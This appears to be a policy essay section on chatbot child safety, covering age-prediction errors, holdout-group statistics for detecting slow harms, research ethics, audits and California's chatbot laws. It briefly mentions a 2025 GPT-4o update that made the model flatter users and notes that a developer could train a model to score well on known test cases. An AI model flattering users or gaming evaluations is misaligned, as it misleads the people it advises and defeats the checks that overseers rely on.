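OpenAI's age prediction can mistake adults for teenagers and teenagers for adults. An adult mistaken for a teenager will probably notice, because ChatGPT begins to refuse some requests. The adult can correct the mistake with a selfie, as The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT* explains. OpenAI has not published how many such cases there are or how long a correction usually takes. Robbie Torney, who heads AI assessments at Common Sense Media, told Engadget that OpenAI had released no error rates for either kind of mistake.

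Even a low error rate would affect many people. ChatGPT has over a billion weekly users, according to its developer. If 900 million of them are adults and the system mistakes 1 percent of those adults for teenagers, nine million adults would get the teen version.

A 13-year-old whom the system mistakes for an adult has no reason to complain, and her parents may not know she has an account. In Common Sense Media's tests, some accounts registered as adults never moved to the teen version. These accounts sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days, on subjects such as locker combinations, puberty and lifts from parents, and ChatGPT acknowledged in its replies that the user was 13. A week may be too short for the system to change its estimate, and a few accounts aren't enough to establish an error rate.

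J (2025), in *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers*, points out that ChatGPT relied first on age prediction because it had no other age check, and asks what accuracy is good enough when a 13-year-old can end up with the adult version. Complaints can't be used to settle that question, because nearly all of them will come from adults wrongly given the teen version. A company that adjusted its system until the complaints stopped would give more teenagers the adult version. OpenAI's policy of choosing the teen version when in doubt should counter this, but outsiders can't check the balance between the two kinds of mistake without the error rates.

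### Why slow errors stay hidden

Suppose a model update changes the advice parents get about the walk to school, and this makes some children less confident at fourteen. A mother sees only her own child and can't know how he would have turned out otherwise. Any effect appears years later, at school or at home, where the developer doesn't look. Schools and doctors might notice it, but they don't know which chatbot the family used or what it told them.

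The developer knows who asked and what the model answered, but not what happened to the child. To find out, somebody would have to link chat records with surveys or school files, as researchers in Michigan linked child-protection records with school data. Those researchers could also compare strict and lenient caseworkers, whereas an update for every household leaves no such contrast. The danger of babies sleeping on their fronts was discovered because comparison populations happened to exist, but a developer that wants a comparison has to create one.

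### A holdout group of 100,000 households

Suppose a million households use a model and 1.0 percent of their children suffer some harm in an ordinary year. An update raises this to 1.1 percent. If every household gets the update, about 1,000 more children are harmed, but a parent who knows 100 other families is unlikely to notice a difference.

Suppose instead that the developer randomly picks 10 percent of the households as a holdout group and leaves them on the old version. After a year, about 1,000 children in the 100,000 holdout households have suffered the harm, and about 9,900 in the other 900,000. The two rates will differ slightly by chance even if the update does nothing. The standard error measures how large such chance differences usually are:

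standard error = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of households. With these figures,

√[0.010 × 0.990/100,000 + 0.011 × 0.989/900,000] ≈ 0.00033,

or 0.033 percentage points. The real difference of 0.1 points is about three standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance. A smaller holdout group would be much less useful.

| Households on the old version | Difference in standard errors | Chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level |
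|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0 | 17% |
| 5% | 2.2 | 59% |
| 10% | 3.0 | 85% |
| 50% | 4.9 | Over 99% |

Without a holdout group, the developer can only compare this year's 11,000 cases with last year's 10,000. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of 1,000, so something has changed, but the cause may not be the model. If the rate usually drifts up or down by about 0.1 points a year for other reasons, a rise this large will happen in about one year in six without any update. Adding more households doesn't help, because the drift affects all of them.

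The calculation assumes that somebody records the harm in every household. If researchers could follow only one household in ten, the difference would shrink to about one standard error. The calculation also assumes that the update doesn't affect the holdout families. If they stop their children's walk to school because neighbours with the updated model have done so, the comparison will understate the harm.

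Averages can also hide a serious harm to a small community. Suppose that the update doubles the rate of harm, from 1 to 2 percent, in a community that makes up 1 percent of the households, and affects no one else. The average rises by only 0.01 percentage points, about a third of a standard error, which is too little for the developer to detect in the main comparison. Within the community, the difference is about 2.9 standard errors. The developer could detect it there, but only if it knew which households belonged to the community and examined them separately.

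Checking many groups and outcomes makes false alarms more likely. Among 20 independent comparisons where nothing has changed, the chance that at least one will differ by two or more standard errors is about 61 percent. For three or more standard errors, it is about 5 percent. A developer that searches widely therefore needs a strict test, which requires a larger holdout group.

### Testing on children

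Keeping some families on an old version means some children get what may prove to be the worse product. In the example, about 100 children avoid the harm because their families are in the holdout group. If the update had instead reduced the harm by the same amount, about 100 children in that group would have suffered harm that the update would have prevented.

In medical ethics, the principle of clinical equipoise permits a randomised trial when experts are uncertain which treatment is better. It would allow a trial comparing two ways of settling a toddler. It would not allow a trial that withheld a repair to a suicide alert known to be failing, because every family should get that repair at once.

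People often dislike experiments even when they would accept either option being tested. In studies published in 2019, Michelle Meyer and colleagues described two policies that a hospital, company or government might adopt. Many participants thought it less appropriate to compare the policies in a randomised trial than to impose either one on everybody. That preference is hard to defend when nobody knows which policy is better, because imposing one on everybody also exposes people to an untested policy and makes its effects harder to learn. But participants may have reasonably worried about consent. In 2014, there was an outcry when people learned that Facebook had altered the posts shown to nearly 700,000 users, without telling them, to study their moods.

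Children can't consent for themselves in most research. American federal rules generally require a parent's permission and, if the child is old enough, the child's agreement. Those rules mainly cover research that the government funds or regulates, so they often don't apply when a company compares two versions of its own product. The company also can't ask a parent when a teenager's account has no parent linked to it. Families who agree to take part may also differ from those who refuse.

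A staggered launch avoids some of these objections. Everyone gets the update within a few months, in random order, and the developer can stop the launch if the early group does badly. This works for harms that appear within weeks, such as lost sleep or needless alerts, but a delay of a few months is too short to show how a year of being driven to school affects a child at fourteen.

Companies already run some tests on young users with little care for timing. In one of Common Sense Media's test conversations, a tester posing as a teenager described hearing voices after four days without sleep. ChatGPT's interface interrupted with a prompt to choose between two responses from a "new version". Such choices add to the sort of approval data that misled OpenAI about GPT-4o, and in a real conversation like this one, the company would be collecting them from someone who needs help.

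### What Allegheny's screeners caught

People who see individual cases can sometimes catch faults before statistical comparisons reveal them. Since August 2016, hotline screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have seen a computer-generated score from 1 to 20 for the families in each call. The score estimates the risk that the county's child welfare agency will later place a child in foster care. For the highest-risk calls, the default was to investigate, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to close one.

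Early in the tool's use, a technical fault caused it to miscalculate some of the inputs to the score, so screeners saw scores that were too high or too low for some families. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova later calculated the correct scores and published a comparison with the ones shown to screeners in 2020. Screeners had been less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could see when a score didn't fit.

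The screeners didn't correct every error, and overriding a score protected one family but didn't fix the software. Whoever maintains the tool can still tell from an unusual number of overrides that something is wrong. The county could also recompute the scores afterwards because it had kept the data.

Like Allegheny's screeners, the people who review conversations before OpenAI alerts a parent can stop a false alarm. But the screeners handled every call, including those with a low score. OpenAI's reviewers see only the conversations that the software has flagged, so they can't catch the ones it missed. When a chatbot answers a mother's question about the walk, nobody reviews the answer before she reads it.

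### Change logs and outside tests

A published change log can at least show when a standard may have changed. OpenAI didn't announce the April 2025 update beforehand because it expected the change to be subtle, and it admits its release notes contained too little information. The software developer Willison (2025) found OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin" but praised the second as similar to a good report on a service failure. OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

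A log of intended changes wouldn't have helped much in April, because nobody at OpenAI intended the flattery. A more useful log would also include results, such as how often the old and new versions called each of fifty family situations neglect. If that rate jumped from 2 to 60 percent for the walk to school, readers could see it on the day of the release. The developer could train its model to do well on cases it knew about, so independent researchers would need to keep some cases secret.

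Outsiders can do much of this testing without permission, as Common Sense Media did, if they test often enough to have a recent baseline. But they can't measure how many alerts the company should have sent and didn't, because that requires an auditor to examine conversations the software did not flag. If one conversation in 1,000 involves a crisis, a random sample of 10,000 will contain only about ten, too few for a reliable estimate. The auditor could sample more heavily from conversations that came close to triggering an alert, but would still have to read the private messages of teenagers who never agreed to it. Strict confidentiality would reduce the harm to their privacy but not eliminate it.

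### What the law requires

No US federal law requires a developer to test a change in its model's parenting advice. California has gone further than most states. Its chatbot law, in force since January 2026, requires protocols for suicide and self-harm, and some extra measures when a company knows a user is a minor. On 10 September 2026 the governor signed a much longer statute, SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. The Los Angeles Times article *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) reports that OpenAI publicly supported it.

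The new law covers companion chatbots, which it defines as chatbots that can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. According to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), this probably includes some general-purpose chatbots. The main duties that could expose a faulty update take effect in stages (National Law Review, *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, 2026).

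| From | Duty |
|---|---|
| 1 July 2027 | The company assesses risks to children before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot, and lets outsiders report incidents to it |
| 1 January 2028 | The company has tested whether children and parents can find and use the safety controls; the state attorney general runs a public complaints system |
| 1 January 2029 | An independent auditor has completed a first child-safety audit, with further audits every two years and before a substantial change that increases the risk to children |

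Companies must publish a short summary of each audit and send a summary to the attorney general, though those with revenue below $500 million are exempt from this until 2032. Two years between audits is a long time for a model that changes several times a year. A company has to order an extra audit only if it judges that a change is substantial and raises the risk. OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update to be subtle, so a similar update might not trigger an extra audit.

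The law also doesn't cover most of the walk-to-school problem. Its duties concern children who use a chatbot, but the mother asks from an adult's account. A year of needless lifts to school is probably not among the harms that a company has to assess, which include physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, invasion of privacy and unlawful discrimination.

Families can sue over some violations, but only for actual harm, and emotional harm has to be serious. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A fault that affects many children could become very expensive, which gives companies a reason to prevent faults but may also make them reluctant to run a study that could prove they knew about one.

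The California bill may not give researchers any new access. An early version told the attorney general to set up a process for qualified researchers, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, which the bill's authors published when it passed, doesn't include that process in its list of requirements. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest online platforms and search engines. If a platform suspends someone, the act also gives them the right to complain to the company and then go to an outside dispute body, an option Mark didn't have. Lawmakers wrote those rules mainly for services that publish or find other people's material, and it is less clear how far they cover private conversations with a chatbot.
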